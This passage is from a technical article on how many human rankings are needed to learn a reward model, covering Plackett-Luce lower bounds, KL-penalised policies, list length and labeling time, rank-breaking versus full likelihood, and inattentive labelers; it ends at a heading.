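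The oracle bound counts how often each option appears and ignores which options it appears with. The second bound takes this into account. Link two options every time a list contains both, giving the link a weight of 1/(K − 1). The graph's Laplacian is the matrix with each option's total weight on the diagonal and minus the weight of each link elsewhere. Its eigenvalues 0 = λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ … ≤ λ_d measure how well the links connect the options. For lists of K options, the Cramér-Rao bound on the expected squared error is

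(1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_d) / (1 − H_K/K), with H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

The denominator reflects the information in a ranking when all rewards are equal. In the example with 100 options, the bound is 5.1 if the lists mix the options evenly. If the learner instead arranges the options in a ring and compares each one only with its two neighbours, the Cramér-Rao bound is 17 times as high as it would be if the same number of comparisons covered all pairs equally. The oracle bound is the same for both designs.

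If the lists never mix two groups of options, λ₂ is zero and the Cramér-Rao bound is infinite, because the rankings don't show how the rewards in one group compare with those in the other. But this bound holds only for unbiased estimators, which are right on average for every θ. An estimator that always returns zeros is biased, and its squared error is at most db². Hajek and colleagues suspect that a bound with the same scaling holds for every estimator but have no proof.

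A learner that can choose its lists can draw them at random. Hajek and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood then has a squared error of order d² ln d/(KT) for fixed b, which is within a logarithmic factor of the oracle bound. For pairs, the Laplacian divided by T is the matrix Σ from the fixed-dataset bound, so a poorly connected graph means poor coverage.

### Finding the best option from winners

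Often the learner only has to find a good option, and the person names only the best option in each list. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, ask how many queries this takes when the learner can choose each list adaptively. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return an option that would beat the best one in a pairwise comparison with probability above 1/2 − ε. For small ε, this means that its reward is within about 4ε of the highest. They prove that the expected number of queries is at least of order

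(d/ε²) · ln(1/δ),

whatever the list length. Longer lists don't help, because a single choice carries about as much information in a long list as in a short one.

The proof uses a change of measure, comparing one base case with d − 1 alternatives. In the base case, option 1 has a small reward ρ > 0 and all the others have reward 0, with ρ chosen so that option 1 beats any other with probability 1/2 + ε. Each alternative raises the reward of one other option a to 2ρ and changes nothing else, so a becomes the only acceptable answer.

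1. The learner must return option 1 with probability at least 1 − δ in the base case and at most δ in each alternative. To behave so differently, it needs data whose KL divergence between the two cases is at least ln(1/(2.4δ)).
2. Only lists that contain option a help to detect its alternative. In a list of K options, a wins about one time in K, and the divergence per query is at most (R − 1/R)²/K, where R = exp(ρ).
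3. One list can test up to K alternatives at once. Added up over all of them, its divergence is at most (R − 1/R)², and K has cancelled.
4. All d − 1 alternatives need enough divergence, so the expected number of queries in the base case is at least (d − 1) ln(1/(2.4δ))/(R − 1/R)².

For 100 options, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives at least 2,262 queries for lists of any length.

Saha and Gopalan show that the minimum number of queries falls by a factor of m when the person orders the best m options. The proof above extends to this case because a top-m answer consists of m choices, and steps 2 and 3 apply to each choice with K replaced by the number of remaining options. The total divergence per query is therefore at most m(R − 1/R)². In the example, the minimum is 754 queries when the person orders the best three options. For full rankings of nine options it is 283, using m = 8 because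 the last choice is certain.

The list length also cancels in the methods that reach this rate. One of them, Trace-the-Best, shows a current champion with K − 1 challengers, repeats the same list (2K/ε²) ln(2d/δ) times, and replaces the champion if a challenger has clearly done better. Longer lists mean fewer groups of challengers, but each group needs proportionally more repetitions. The constants are much larger than in the lower bound. In the example, Trace-the-Best would need about 930,000 queries with lists of nine and 1.6 million with pairs.

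The number of queries here grows like d, whereas on the unit sphere the number of rankings needed to reach a gap of g grows like d²/(Kg²). With separate options, the learner needs to know each reward only to within about ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² informative choices per option. On the sphere, the reward of the best answer combines all d entries of θ. In the hard cases, each entry is only about g/√d in size, so finding its sign takes d times as much information.

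This comparison also shows that the guarantee based on Λ can be loose. For one prompt and 100 separate options, evenly spread comparisons give Λ ≈ 7, so the guarantee for the pessimistic policy is of order d/√T. The best option can be found with a smaller error, of order √(d/T) up to a logarithm. The guarantee does match the lower bound for the hardest problems with a given Λ.

Ordering all the options costs an extra logarithm. In Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, the number of winner queries for a near-correct ordering is of order

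(d/ε²) · ln(d/δ).

The whole ordering must be right with probability 1 − δ, so the failure probability for each option can be only about δ/d. With 100 options and δ = 0.01, this raises the logarithm from ln(1/δ) ≈ 4.6 to ln(d/δ) ≈ 9.2. Top-m answers again reduce the number of queries by a factor of m. For these answers, the matching lower bound covers symmetric methods, which ignore how the options are labeled.

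This measure of accuracy gives little weight to errors on bad options, because it applies the tolerance ε to the exponentials of the rewards, scaled so that the largest is 1. Two options with rewards 5 and 6 below the best have scaled exponentials of 0.0067 and 0.0025. With ε = 0.01, a method can put them in the wrong order and still meet the tolerance, even though their rewards differ by 1.

### Other kinds of noise

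The Plackett-Luce model is one of many in which a person ranks options by reward plus random noise. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, from October 2026, allows any noise whose density has a concave logarithm. This includes normal, logistic and uniform noise, and the Gumbel noise that produces the Plackett-Luce model. Every ranking includes all the options, and the learner must correctly order every pair whose rewards differ by at least ε.

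Let V be the largest variance the noise may have. For δ up to 1/4 and ε below 0.39√V, there are a noise distribution and a set of rewards for which the expected number of full rankings is at least

V/(π²ε²) · ln(1/(3δ)).

The hard instance uses Gumbel noise and two candidate sets of rewards. In the first, option 1 has reward ε and the others have reward 0, while in the second, option 2 has reward ε instead. The learner only has to find out which of these two options is better. The proof goes through the ranking one choice at a time and shows that the KL divergence between the two cases is at most π²ε²/V per ranking.

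The number of options doesn't appear in the bound, because every ranking includes the two that matter. This agrees with the result for top-m answers. A full ranking of d options has m = d, so (d/ε²)/m is 1/ε².

The hidden-score argument gives a better constant than the published bound on the divergence, which is 6ε² for standard Gumbel noise. If the learner could see the scores behind each ranking, the divergence for that noise would be exp(ε) + exp(−ε) − 2, or about ε². With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this raises the minimum number of rankings from 58 to about 350.

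The hard instance is a Plackett-Luce model, so the theorem doesn't show whether other noise is equally hard. For normal noise with variance V, a bound follows from comparing the hidden scores in the two cases. Their divergence is ε²/V per set of scores, so the learner needs at least (V/ε²) ln(1/(3δ)) rankings. The oracle bound of Hajek and colleagues also extends to other noise, with twice the Fisher information of the noise replacing the first 2 in its denominator. The Fisher information of normal noise is 1/V, so the bound on the parameter error also grows with V.

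A simple method that counts how often each option ranks above each other option matches the V/ε² rate up to logarithmic factors, and it does not require knowing the shape of the noise. If the noise is log-concave with variance at most V, and two options' rewards differ by a small ε, the better option ranks above the other with probability at least 1/2 + ε/(2√(6V)). Ordering the two options is therefore like finding which way a coin is biased when the bias is proportional to ε/√V.

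When the person names only the winner, the minimum becomes of order V/(P_min·ε²), where P_min is the probability that the least likely winner comes first. If eight of ten options have reward 0 and the other two have −5 and −6, the worst option wins about once in 3,200 queries under Plackett-Luce, so the learner rarely sees evidence about its place. The earlier rate of (d/ε²) ln(d/δ) avoids the 1/P_min factor only because its measure of accuracy ignores the order of such options. If all ten rewards are nearly equal, P_min is close to 1/10 and both results have the same dependence on d and ε, apart from the logarithm.

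### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models usually don't let the model maximise the learned reward without restraint. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model before it learns from rankings. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, write the value of a policy π for one prompt as

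V(π) = average reward under π − (1/η) · KL(π, π₀).

A small η means a strong penalty. The policy with the highest value is

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(η r(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It prefers better answers without committing to a single one.

To find the cost of an estimation error, solve this equation for r(a) and substitute the result into V(π). The terms with π₀ cancel, leaving

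V(π*) − V(π) = KL(π, π*)/η.

Now suppose the learner computes its policy from an estimate r̂ in place of r. This policy and π* have the same form and differ only through the error r̂ − r. By the same Taylor expansion as in the KL lemma of the lower-bound proof, the divergence is about half the variance of η(r̂ − r), so

gap ≈ (η/2) · variance of r̂ − r over the answers.

The gap is now quadratic in the error. Suppose A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, but the estimate puts B ahead by 0.1. A greedy policy picks B and loses 0.1. If η = 1 and the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the penalised policy gives A with probability 0.475 instead of the ideal 0.525, and the gap is 0.005. If the true and estimated differences are both ten times smaller, the greedy loss falls by a factor of 10 and the penalised gap by a factor of 100.

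The squared error in a well-covered reward is typically of order d/T, so the gap is too. On the unit sphere, T comparisons of random pairs with nearly equal rewards leave a parameter error of about 2d²/T. If the reference policy is uniform over the sphere, the variance of the reward error is the parameter error divided by d, or 2d/T. The gap is then about ηd/T for small η. With 100 features, 10,000 comparisons and η = 1, this is 0.01. Without the penalty, no method can guarantee a gap below 0.035.

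A policy computed from an estimate of θ can't improve on this rate. For some θ, the parameter error is at least d²/(24KT), so the penalised gap is at least about ηd/(48KT) when η is small.

The faster rate is consistent with the lower bound of order d/√(KT) because the two gaps are measured against different standards. The penalised gap compares the learner with π*, which loses some reward because the penalty keeps it close to π₀. This loss remains as T grows and the learner approaches π*. The faster rate also requires a fixed η. On the sphere, once η is of order √(KT), the penalty is too weak to soften the choice in the hardest cases, and the slower rate returns.

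Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a penalty can serve as a practical substitute for pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to answers that the data cover. This works only if the data cover the answers that the reference policy gives. In the four-answer example, take η = 1 and a uniform reference policy. If B wins its only comparison with C, the penalised gap stays at about 0.60 however many comparisons of A with B the data contain.

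### The rates compared

The table gives the order of the smallest error that a method can guarantee after T queries. It leaves out constants, factors that depend on B or δ, and most logarithms.

| Setting | Feedback | Loss | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, learner chooses the lists | Full ranking of K | Suboptimality gap | d/√(KT) |
| Linear reward, fixed dataset with coverage coefficient Λ | Pairwise comparison | Suboptimality gap | Λ√(d/T) |
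| d separate options, well-mixed lists | Full ranking of K | Parameter error | d²/(KT) |
| d separate options, learner chooses the lists | Winner of K | Shortfall of the chosen option | √(d/T) |
| d separate options, learner chooses the lists | Best m in order | Shortfall of the chosen option | √(d/(mT)) |
| d separate options, learner chooses the lists | Winner of K | Largest misordered difference between exponentials of rewards | √(d ln d/T) |
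| Log-concave noise with variance up to V, all options in every list | Full ranking | Largest misordered difference in reward | √(V/T) |
| Log-concave noise with variance up to V, all options in every list | Winner | Largest misordered difference in reward | √(V/(P_min·T)) |
| Linear reward with a KL penalty, well-covered data | Pairwise comparison | Penalised gap | ηd/T |

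## Planning a ranking dataset: budget, list length and estimator

Anyone collecting human rankings has to decide how many to collect, how many answers to put in each list, and how to fit the reward. The lower bounds are directly relevant to the first decision. The other two depend on how much information a ranking contains and how long it takes to produce.

### From a target gap to a number of rankings

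The first step is to choose a target for the suboptimality gap, which is easier to judge as a preference rate. A target of 0.01 is very strict, because when the policy's answer has a reward 0.01 below the best answer's, a person comparing the two prefers the best one only 50.25% of the time. The rate is 52.5% for a gap of 0.1 and 73% for a gap of 1.

For a gap of g, the published bound, with the better constant from the short route, requires at least d²/(512K²g²) rankings. The sharper bound requires at least d²/(400Kg²). Both are valid, but the second is always larger, so it determines the minimum number of rankings. The table shows the results in millions of rankings for d = 2,048 and g = 0.01.

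| List length K | Published bound | Sharper bound | Estimate for maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.5 | 52.4 | 3,780 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 26.2 | 1,480 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 545 |

The last column estimates how many rankings would be enough on the unit sphere. It comes from a large-sample approximation, not a proof.

1. With well-spread lists, maximum likelihood has a parameter error of about E = d²/(tT), where t is the trace of the information in one ranking (1, 2.56 and 6.94 for the three list lengths).
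2. In 2,048 dimensions, the error is almost perpendicular to θ. If θ has length R, the policy therefore has a gap of about R(1 − R/√(R² + E)).
3. This is largest when R is about 0.79√E, where it equals 0.30√E. Setting it equal to g gives T = 0.09d²/(tg²).

For lists of four, the number of rankings needed to guarantee a gap of 0.01 is between 26 million and about 1.5 billion. Even the lower figure is infeasible, since one person spending five minutes per ranking and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,100 years. Accepting a gap of 0.1 divides every figure in the table by 100.

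### Why real projects need far fewer

These budgets are for a guarantee that covers every possible θ, and the hard cases don't much resemble real preference data. The figure of 26 million comes from a case where θ has length 0.08. In that case, the best and worst possible answers differ in reward by only 0.16, and a person prefers the best to the worst 54% of the time.

Labeler agreement shows that real answers differ much more in reward than random answers on the sphere do. Even if θ had length 1, two random answers on the 2,048-dimensional sphere would typically differ in reward by about 0.03, and two labelers would agree on the better one barely more than half the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the labelers who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

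One likely reason is that real features vary mainly in a few directions. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold. If the answers to each prompt differed in only 100 of the 2,048 directions, we could replace d with 100 in the formulas. For lists of four and a gap of 0.01, the lower bound would fall from 26.2 million rankings to 62,500. For a gap of 0.1, the lower bound would be 625 rankings, and the estimate for maximum likelihood would be about 35,000.

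A planner can roughly estimate this effective dimension before collecting any rankings by subtracting each prompt's average feature vector from the vectors of its answers, then counting the directions that hold most of the remaining variance. The subtraction is needed because rankings reveal only differences between answers to the same prompt. The count can be misleading if people care about something that varies little, such as a rare factual error.

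InstructGPT's reward model shows how loose the worst-case bound can be. With 2,048 features and lists of nine, no method can guarantee a gap below 0.12 until it has about 78,000 rankings. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues still found that reward models trained on four groups of labelers predicted the preferences of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

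#### Estimating the budget from a pilot

A small pilot gives a better forecast of the error than the bounds do. The planner can split the pilot's rankings at random into two halves, fit a reward to each, and compare the two fits on the reward differences between new pairs of answers. The error variance usually falls like 1/T, so the fit to each half has twice the error variance of a fit to the whole pilot, and the difference between the two fits has four times the variance of the full fit. The typical error of the full fit is therefore half the typical disagreement between the two halves.

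Suppose a pilot has 2,000 rankings, and estimates of a reward difference fitted to its two halves typically differ by 0.8. A fit to all 2,000 then has a typical error of 0.4. Reducing this to 0.1 takes 16 times as much data, or 32,000 rankings.

The disagreement between the two fits measures only random error. If the features can't represent what people value, both fits are wrong in the same way, and comparing them doesn't reveal it. A strong penalty on large weights also makes the fits agree more than their accuracy justifies.

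Having two people label some of the same pairs lets you estimate the average logistic slope, which determines the information in a comparison. If both people have the same rewards and pick the better answer with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average slope, p(1 − p), is half the disagreement rate. For InstructGPT's labelers, the average slope is 0.137, or 55% of the maximum of 0.25.

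Agreement also depends on the criterion. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. Halving the disagreement rates gives average slopes of 0.15 and 0.07, so measuring differences in harmlessness with the same precision takes about twice as many comparisons. Identifying the less harmful answer is easier, though, because the choices are more consistent. If labelers have different tastes, part of their disagreement isn't random noise, and half the disagreement rate overstates the slope.

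### How many answers to put in a list

Longer lists carry more information but take longer to rank. As calculated earlier, when rewards are nearly equal, a ranking of four random answers carries as much information as 3.8 separate pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine as much as 12.3. The best list length K therefore depends on how labeling time grows with K.

Measured times are scarce, and most come from tasks much shorter than judging chatbot answers. *Beyond Labels* (2026) timed crowdworkers who ranked words by sentiment. Each participant answered 20 ranking queries and 20 queries that asked for only one item from the list. A linear function of the number of words fitted ranking time significantly better than a purely quadratic one, but this doesn't exclude a smaller quadratic term on top of the linear one.

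For longer material, reading takes up much of the annotation time. Eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) needed about 10 seconds per judgement, and reading the captions accounted for a significant part of that. The annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) read a deliberately difficult question and two long answers, and took 419 seconds to choose the better answer. When they also marked the passages they liked or disliked, which they had already read, the time rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds.

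As a simple model, suppose a labeler needs one minute to read the prompt and one minute to read and place each answer, so a list of K answers takes K + 1 minutes. The table gives the information collected per hour, in units of the information from one comparison between two random answers. The fourth column adds 10 seconds for every pair of answers on the list, in case labelers check each answer against all the others. The last column uses the simple model again.

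| List length K | Minutes per list | Full ranking, per hour | Full ranking with time for each pair, per hour | Winner only, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 35 | 31 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 46 | 38 | 18 |
| 7 | 8 | 66 | 46 | 13 |
| 9 | 10 | 74 | 46 | 11 |

If ranking time grows linearly with list length, longer lists always yield more information per hour, although the gain tapers off. Going from two answers to four more than doubles the information per hour, and going from four to nine adds another 61%. If each pair of answers in the list adds extra time, the best length is eight, but anything from seven to ten is almost as good. If the pair of long answers that took 419 seconds is typical, each unit of time is about 140 seconds instead of 60. This changes the hourly figures but not the order of the list lengths in the linear-time model.

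If the labeler names only the winner, lists of two or three are best, because a longer list adds reading time but hardly any information.

A full ranking has an advantage over separate pairs because the annotator reads each answer once and uses it in several comparisons. If reading took no time and every comparison took the same time, separate pairs would be better. Sorting four answers takes at least log₂(4!) ≈ 4.6 comparisons on average, but the resulting ranking is only as informative as 3.8 independent comparisons. For nine answers, the figures are 18.5 and 12.3.

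*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses this kind of accounting, with a budget that counts the pairwise comparisons in a simulated sort. Its experiment varied test sets for reward models, not training data, and measured how well accuracy on the test set predicts the quality of the resulting policy. When the policy picked the best of several sampled answers, more answers per prompt in the test set improved the prediction, but the benefit shrank quickly when the budget was small. When the policy was trained on the reward by reinforcement learning, more answers per prompt gave no significant advantage.

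The table also assumes that the developer samples answers at random, in which case moving from pairs to lists of nine multiplies the information per hour by 3.7. If the developer can instead pair answers with opposite features, the same move only about doubles it under the linear model.

With longer lists, the same budget also covers fewer prompts. In 1,000 hours, labelers can rank pairs for 20,000 prompts but lists of nine for only 6,000. Covering fewer prompts does no harm in the linear model, because θ is the same for every prompt and a list of nine can give information about up to eight directions at once. But if people apply different standards to poetry and programming, 6,000 prompts may be too few to learn both.

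People can compare only so many items at once, which also limits list length. Zhu and colleagues treat K as a small constant for this reason and cite a recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options. In the model that adds time for each pair, there is also almost no gain beyond seven, so lists of four to seven are a reasonable default when answers take longer to read than to compare. A pilot that times labelers at two or three list lengths would determine which to use for a particular task.

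### InstructGPT's procedure and later methods

InstructGPT, from 2022, is the best-known example of ranking lists at this scale. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues say they did this to collect comparisons faster. The 33,000 prompts give between 198,000 and 1.2 million implied pairs, but if the rewards are nearly equal, the rankings contain only as much information as 126,000 to 407,000 separate comparisons.

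Ouyang and colleagues first split the rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass. In a list of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled data could use the same answer for eight separate updates. When they instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step as a single batch element, the reward model no longer overfitted, and its accuracy on held-out data improved considerably. Training also took less compute, because the network processed each answer once rather than once for every pair containing it.

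The same precaution applies to evaluation. If a ranking has pairs in both the training and test sets, the reward model has already trained on the test answers, and its measured accuracy is too high. Ouyang and colleagues divided their data by user, so no user's prompts appeared in more than one part.

For a limited budget, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) proposes Swiss InfoGain, a method for choosing which pairs to show, and finds that it extracts more information per preference. The passages that annotators marked in the experiment with long answers can also provide more data per labeling session. A language model rewrites each disliked passage, and every rewrite gives a new training pair. This produced 10.4 pairs per session instead of one, but the gain in information is smaller than that number suggests because most of the pairs share the same two original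 answers.

Response times are also informative, because people often decide faster when their preference is stronger, and recording them costs almost nothing. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts a labeler's comparisons from fastest to slowest and treats the result as a ranking by strength of preference. It then fits a Plackett-Luce model in which each option is a comparison, scored by the difference in reward between the winner and the loser. An extra option with score zero always comes last, which pushes the winner's estimated reward above the loser's.

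In simulations, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit while using only 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues confirmed with a shuffled-times control that the gain depended on informative response times. They simulated those times, so the saving with real labelers may differ. Sorting each labeler's comparisons separately matters because some people are slower than others whatever they are judging.

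### Full likelihood or rank-breaking

After collecting the rankings, the developer can fit the full Plackett-Luce likelihood or use rank-breaking, which treats all the implied pairs as independent. InstructGPT used rank-breaking. Both methods converge to the true reward if the Plackett-Luce model holds and the data cover the relevant directions.

Rank-breaking wrongly treats the pairs in a Plackett-Luce ranking as independent, but it still works because each pair, taken alone, follows the Bradley-Terry model. The dependence between pairs makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift its centre. When each item has its own reward, Han and Xu interpret the rank-breaking estimate as the set of rewards for which each item's expected average rank equals its observed average rank.

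This argument requires all the pairs from a ranking. In the earlier example with rewards 1, 0 and −1, A ranks above B 73% of the time. If the developer keeps only neighbouring pairs, A ranks above B in 70% of the pairs containing both, so the fit underestimates the difference in their rewards. Keeping only the best and worst answer of each list makes the fit overestimate it, because A comes first 86% of the time when A and B are at the two ends.

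#### How much information rank-breaking loses

Zhu and colleagues show that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. For nearly equal rewards, we can calculate the difference. The rank-breaking loss for one list has curvature (K/4)·S, where S is the scatter matrix of the features around their average, and the variance of its slope is (K + 1)/3 times as large. The precision of the estimate is the squared curvature divided by this variance, or 3K/[4(K + 1)]·S. Dividing by the Fisher information of the ranking, (K − H_K)/(K − 1)·S with H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, gives the share of the information that rank-breaking uses:

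3K(K − 1) / [4(K + 1)(K − H_K)].

| List length K | Share of information used | Extra rankings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% |
| 7 | 89% | 12% |
| 9 | 88% | 14% |

The share is at least 75% for lists of any length. The choice of estimator matters little when the budget is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

Simulations by Han and Xu agree closely with this calculation. Their analysis, published in the *Annals of Statistics* in October 2025, covers lists of different lengths. One simulation used 200 items with rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, and an equal mix of lists of length three to six. The standard deviation of an estimated reward was 0.131 with rank-breaking, 0.124 with the full likelihood, and 0.220 with only the winner of each list. The ratio of the first two is 1.056, and the calculation predicts 1.057 for this mix of lengths.

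Rank-breaking loses more when list lengths vary and the developer weights the lists badly. InstructGPT's loss averages over the pairs in each list, so a list of nine counts no more than a list of four. With equal numbers of both and nearly equal rewards, this uses only 67% of the information in the rankings. Simply adding up all the pairs uses 84%, and the best weights, proportional to 1/(K + 1) for each pair, use 89%. The full likelihood needs no such adjustment. (These figures are for fixed features. Averaging may have other benefits when the whole network is being trained.)

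#### Where rank-breaking saves computing time

For a list of K answers, the rank-breaking loss has K(K − 1)/2 terms, while the full likelihood has K − 1. To evaluate either loss, the developer first computes the reward of each answer, which takes by far the most computation with a large network.

Rank-breaking saves computing time when a calculation has to average over possible rankings, as it does for the error bars on the fitted rewards. With 1,000 items, Han and Xu's program took 284 seconds to calculate these error bars for the full likelihood and 5.5 seconds for rank-breaking. Much of this difference comes from going through every order, which the calculation over sets of remaining items avoids.

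Adding data can make the error bars less reliable. Han and Xu simulated 300 items, 30 of which formed a small group, and kept adding lists from within that group. For both estimators, the 95% intervals for the group's items covered the true rewards less and less often. The extra lists measured differences within the group very precisely but did little to connect it to the other items, and the formula for the error bars leaves out the errors that spread from those items. A developer who adds many rankings on one topic should therefore also add lists that link it to the rest of the data, where the prompts allow it.

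Choosing lists is the other calculation that averages over rankings. Lee and colleagues found that the rank-breaking version of their list-choosing algorithm, M-AUPO, was faster and more accurate than the full-likelihood version. For lists of ten, the rank-breaking version took 1.3 seconds for 200 rounds instead of 6.9, although its parameter updates take more computation. To predict how informative a list would be, it calculated its score exactly, whereas the full-likelihood version averaged over only five randomly drawn rankings. Lee and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to this difference.

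This result is compatible with the full likelihood's smaller variance. Zhu and colleagues compare two estimators, each maximising its own objective on the same large dataset, whereas Lee and colleagues compare two complete algorithms that choose different lists, take single update steps instead of fully fitting the data, and stop after 200 rounds. An approximation in choosing the lists can easily have a larger effect than losing about 12% of the information.

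The experiment is also too noisy to support a strong conclusion about the estimators. Best&Ref shows only pairs, so the two losses are identical for it, yet its gap differed by 0.01 between the two sets of runs. M-AUPO's gap differed by only 0.02. Rank-breaking can also do better by chance, even when both estimators are fitted to the same data. In Han and Xu's simulations, its largest error over all items was smaller than that of the full likelihood in about one run in five.

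For a dataset that already exists, the full likelihood is the better default, since it uses all the information in the rankings and takes little extra computation to train. Rank-breaking is more practical when the developer has to score thousands of candidate lists between rounds of labeling. The developer can also choose lists with the rank-breaking score and fit the final reward with the full likelihood.

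## When rankings do not follow the model

The lower bounds assume that people rank answers according to the Plackett-Luce model, with a reward that is linear in known features. People don't behave exactly like this, but that matters less for a lower bound than for a guarantee about a particular method, which can fail as soon as labelers depart from the model. If we widen the class of labelers to include people who are inattentive, biased or otherwise inconsistent, the wider class still includes the hard cases, so the lower bound can't decrease.

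This argument requires the wider class to contain the original Plackett-Luce labelers. It doesn't apply if all the labelers are less noisy than the model assumes, or if their feedback includes more than a ranking.

### Less noisy labelers

*Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) gives the Plackett-Luce model a temperature τ, so that the person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(r/τ). In the limit as τ approaches 0, the person always ranks the options in order of reward.

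Dividing every reward by τ turns this person into an ordinary Plackett-Luce labeler with parameter vector θ/τ. The sharper lower bound applies to the rescaled rewards, and multiplying by τ converts it back to the original units. For enough rankings, the gap is therefore at least

τ · d/(20√(KT)).

The lower bound on the number of rankings is proportional to τ². With 2,048 features, lists of four and a target gap of 0.01, it falls from 26 million at τ = 1 to 262,000 at τ = 0.1. It approaches 0 as τ does, but the counting limit of 447 rankings still applies. The bound in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* is also proportional to τ², because the variance of the noise is.

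If the planner states the target as a preference rate, the temperature τ cancels out. With a gap of g, the best answer beats the policy's answer with log-odds g/τ, and the minimum number of rankings depends only on that ratio. For any τ up to 1, keeping the best answer's win rate against the policy's answer to at most 52.5% requires at least 262,000 rankings of four answers.

### Feedback that contains more than an order

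The bound would not apply if a person could state the reward of each answer without error, because 2,048 answers with linearly independent features would then determine θ. People can't give exact scores, but they can give other information along with a ranking.

In *Beyond Labels*, annotators who rank a list also mark the last item in the positive class. With four items, the mark can go in five places, so the number of possible responses rises from 24 to 120, or from 4.6 to 6.9 bits. The mark also shows when all the items are good or all are bad, which a ranking alone cannot show.

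Response times are another source of information. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) models a comparison as a random walk. Evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed proportional to the difference in reward, plus noise, and the person decides when it reaches a barrier on either side. The choices alone then follow the Bradley-Terry model, and decisions are faster on average when the difference in reward is larger.

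Sawarni and colleagues derive the large-sample variance of an estimator that uses both choices and response times. We can use their formula to calculate how many comparisons it takes to measure a difference in reward as precisely as one comparison does when the rewards are equal.

| Gap in reward | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 38 | 2.5 |
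| 10 | 5,500 | 5 |

The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the gap when the learner has only choices, but roughly linearly when it also has response times. This result assumes that the random-walk model is correct. Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, so the benefit with real response times is less certain.

Response times don't help with the hard cases used to prove the lower bound, because the rewards in those cases are nearly equal. In the random-walk model, the KL divergence between the distributions of one timed comparison under two parameter vectors is at most δ²/8, where δ is the change in the reward difference between the two answers from one vector to the other. This is below the limit that the race argument gave for rankings of two answers, so the sharper bound with K = 2 also holds when the learner has response times.

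### Labelers who pay little attention

Xing models a labeler who notices only part of the difference between two answers. The log-odds of preferring A to B are

η + β · (r(A) − r(B)),

where the attention multiplier β says how strongly the true difference affects the choice, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for the first answer shown. With η = 0 and the same β for every comparison, low attention is equivalent to a temperature of 1/β.

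The Fisher information in one label about the difference in reward is at most β²/4, so halving attention quarters the information. To tell whether A's reward is δ higher or δ lower than B's with error probability at most α, the learner needs at least

4(1 − 2α)²/(β²δ²)

labels. Suppose the difference is 1 and the learner wants 99% reliability. At full attention, a slightly tighter form of the bound gives five labels. With β = 0.1, the choices are exactly the same as for a difference of 0.1 at full attention, so the minimum is 384, as calculated earlier for that difference. If β = 0, no number of labels is enough.

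More labels improve the estimate of the product of attention and reward difference, but they can't separate the two factors. An answer with a subtle factual error can look almost as good in the data as a correct one, however many people compare them.

Xing also proves a version for adaptive querying, in which information from the labels adds up over queries and each query's contribution grows with the square of the attention labelers give it. Choosing queries well can't make up for a lack of attention. If checking sources doubles attention, each label carries four times as much information, so slowing labelers down to check is worthwhile as long as a label takes less than four times as long.

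#### Uneven attention can reverse a ranking

When attention differs between comparisons, the data may not fit any single reward. In an example by Xing, answers A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and labelers pay much more attention when comparing B with C than in the other two pairs. The log-odds of choosing the better answer are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C, and 2 for B over C, so most labelers choose correctly in every pair.

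Under a Bradley-Terry reward, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must sum to the log-odds of A over C. Here the first two sum to 2.4, but the third is only 0.4. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks B and has a gap of 1. More data only increases the learner's confidence in this wrong answer.

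Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Inconsistency around cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and reach 4.2% less than one time in a hundred. The misfit is small, at about 0.0013 bits per comparison after correcting for noise. Attention may not be the cause, because combining votes from different people on different prompts can also produce cycles.

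#### Labelers who want different things

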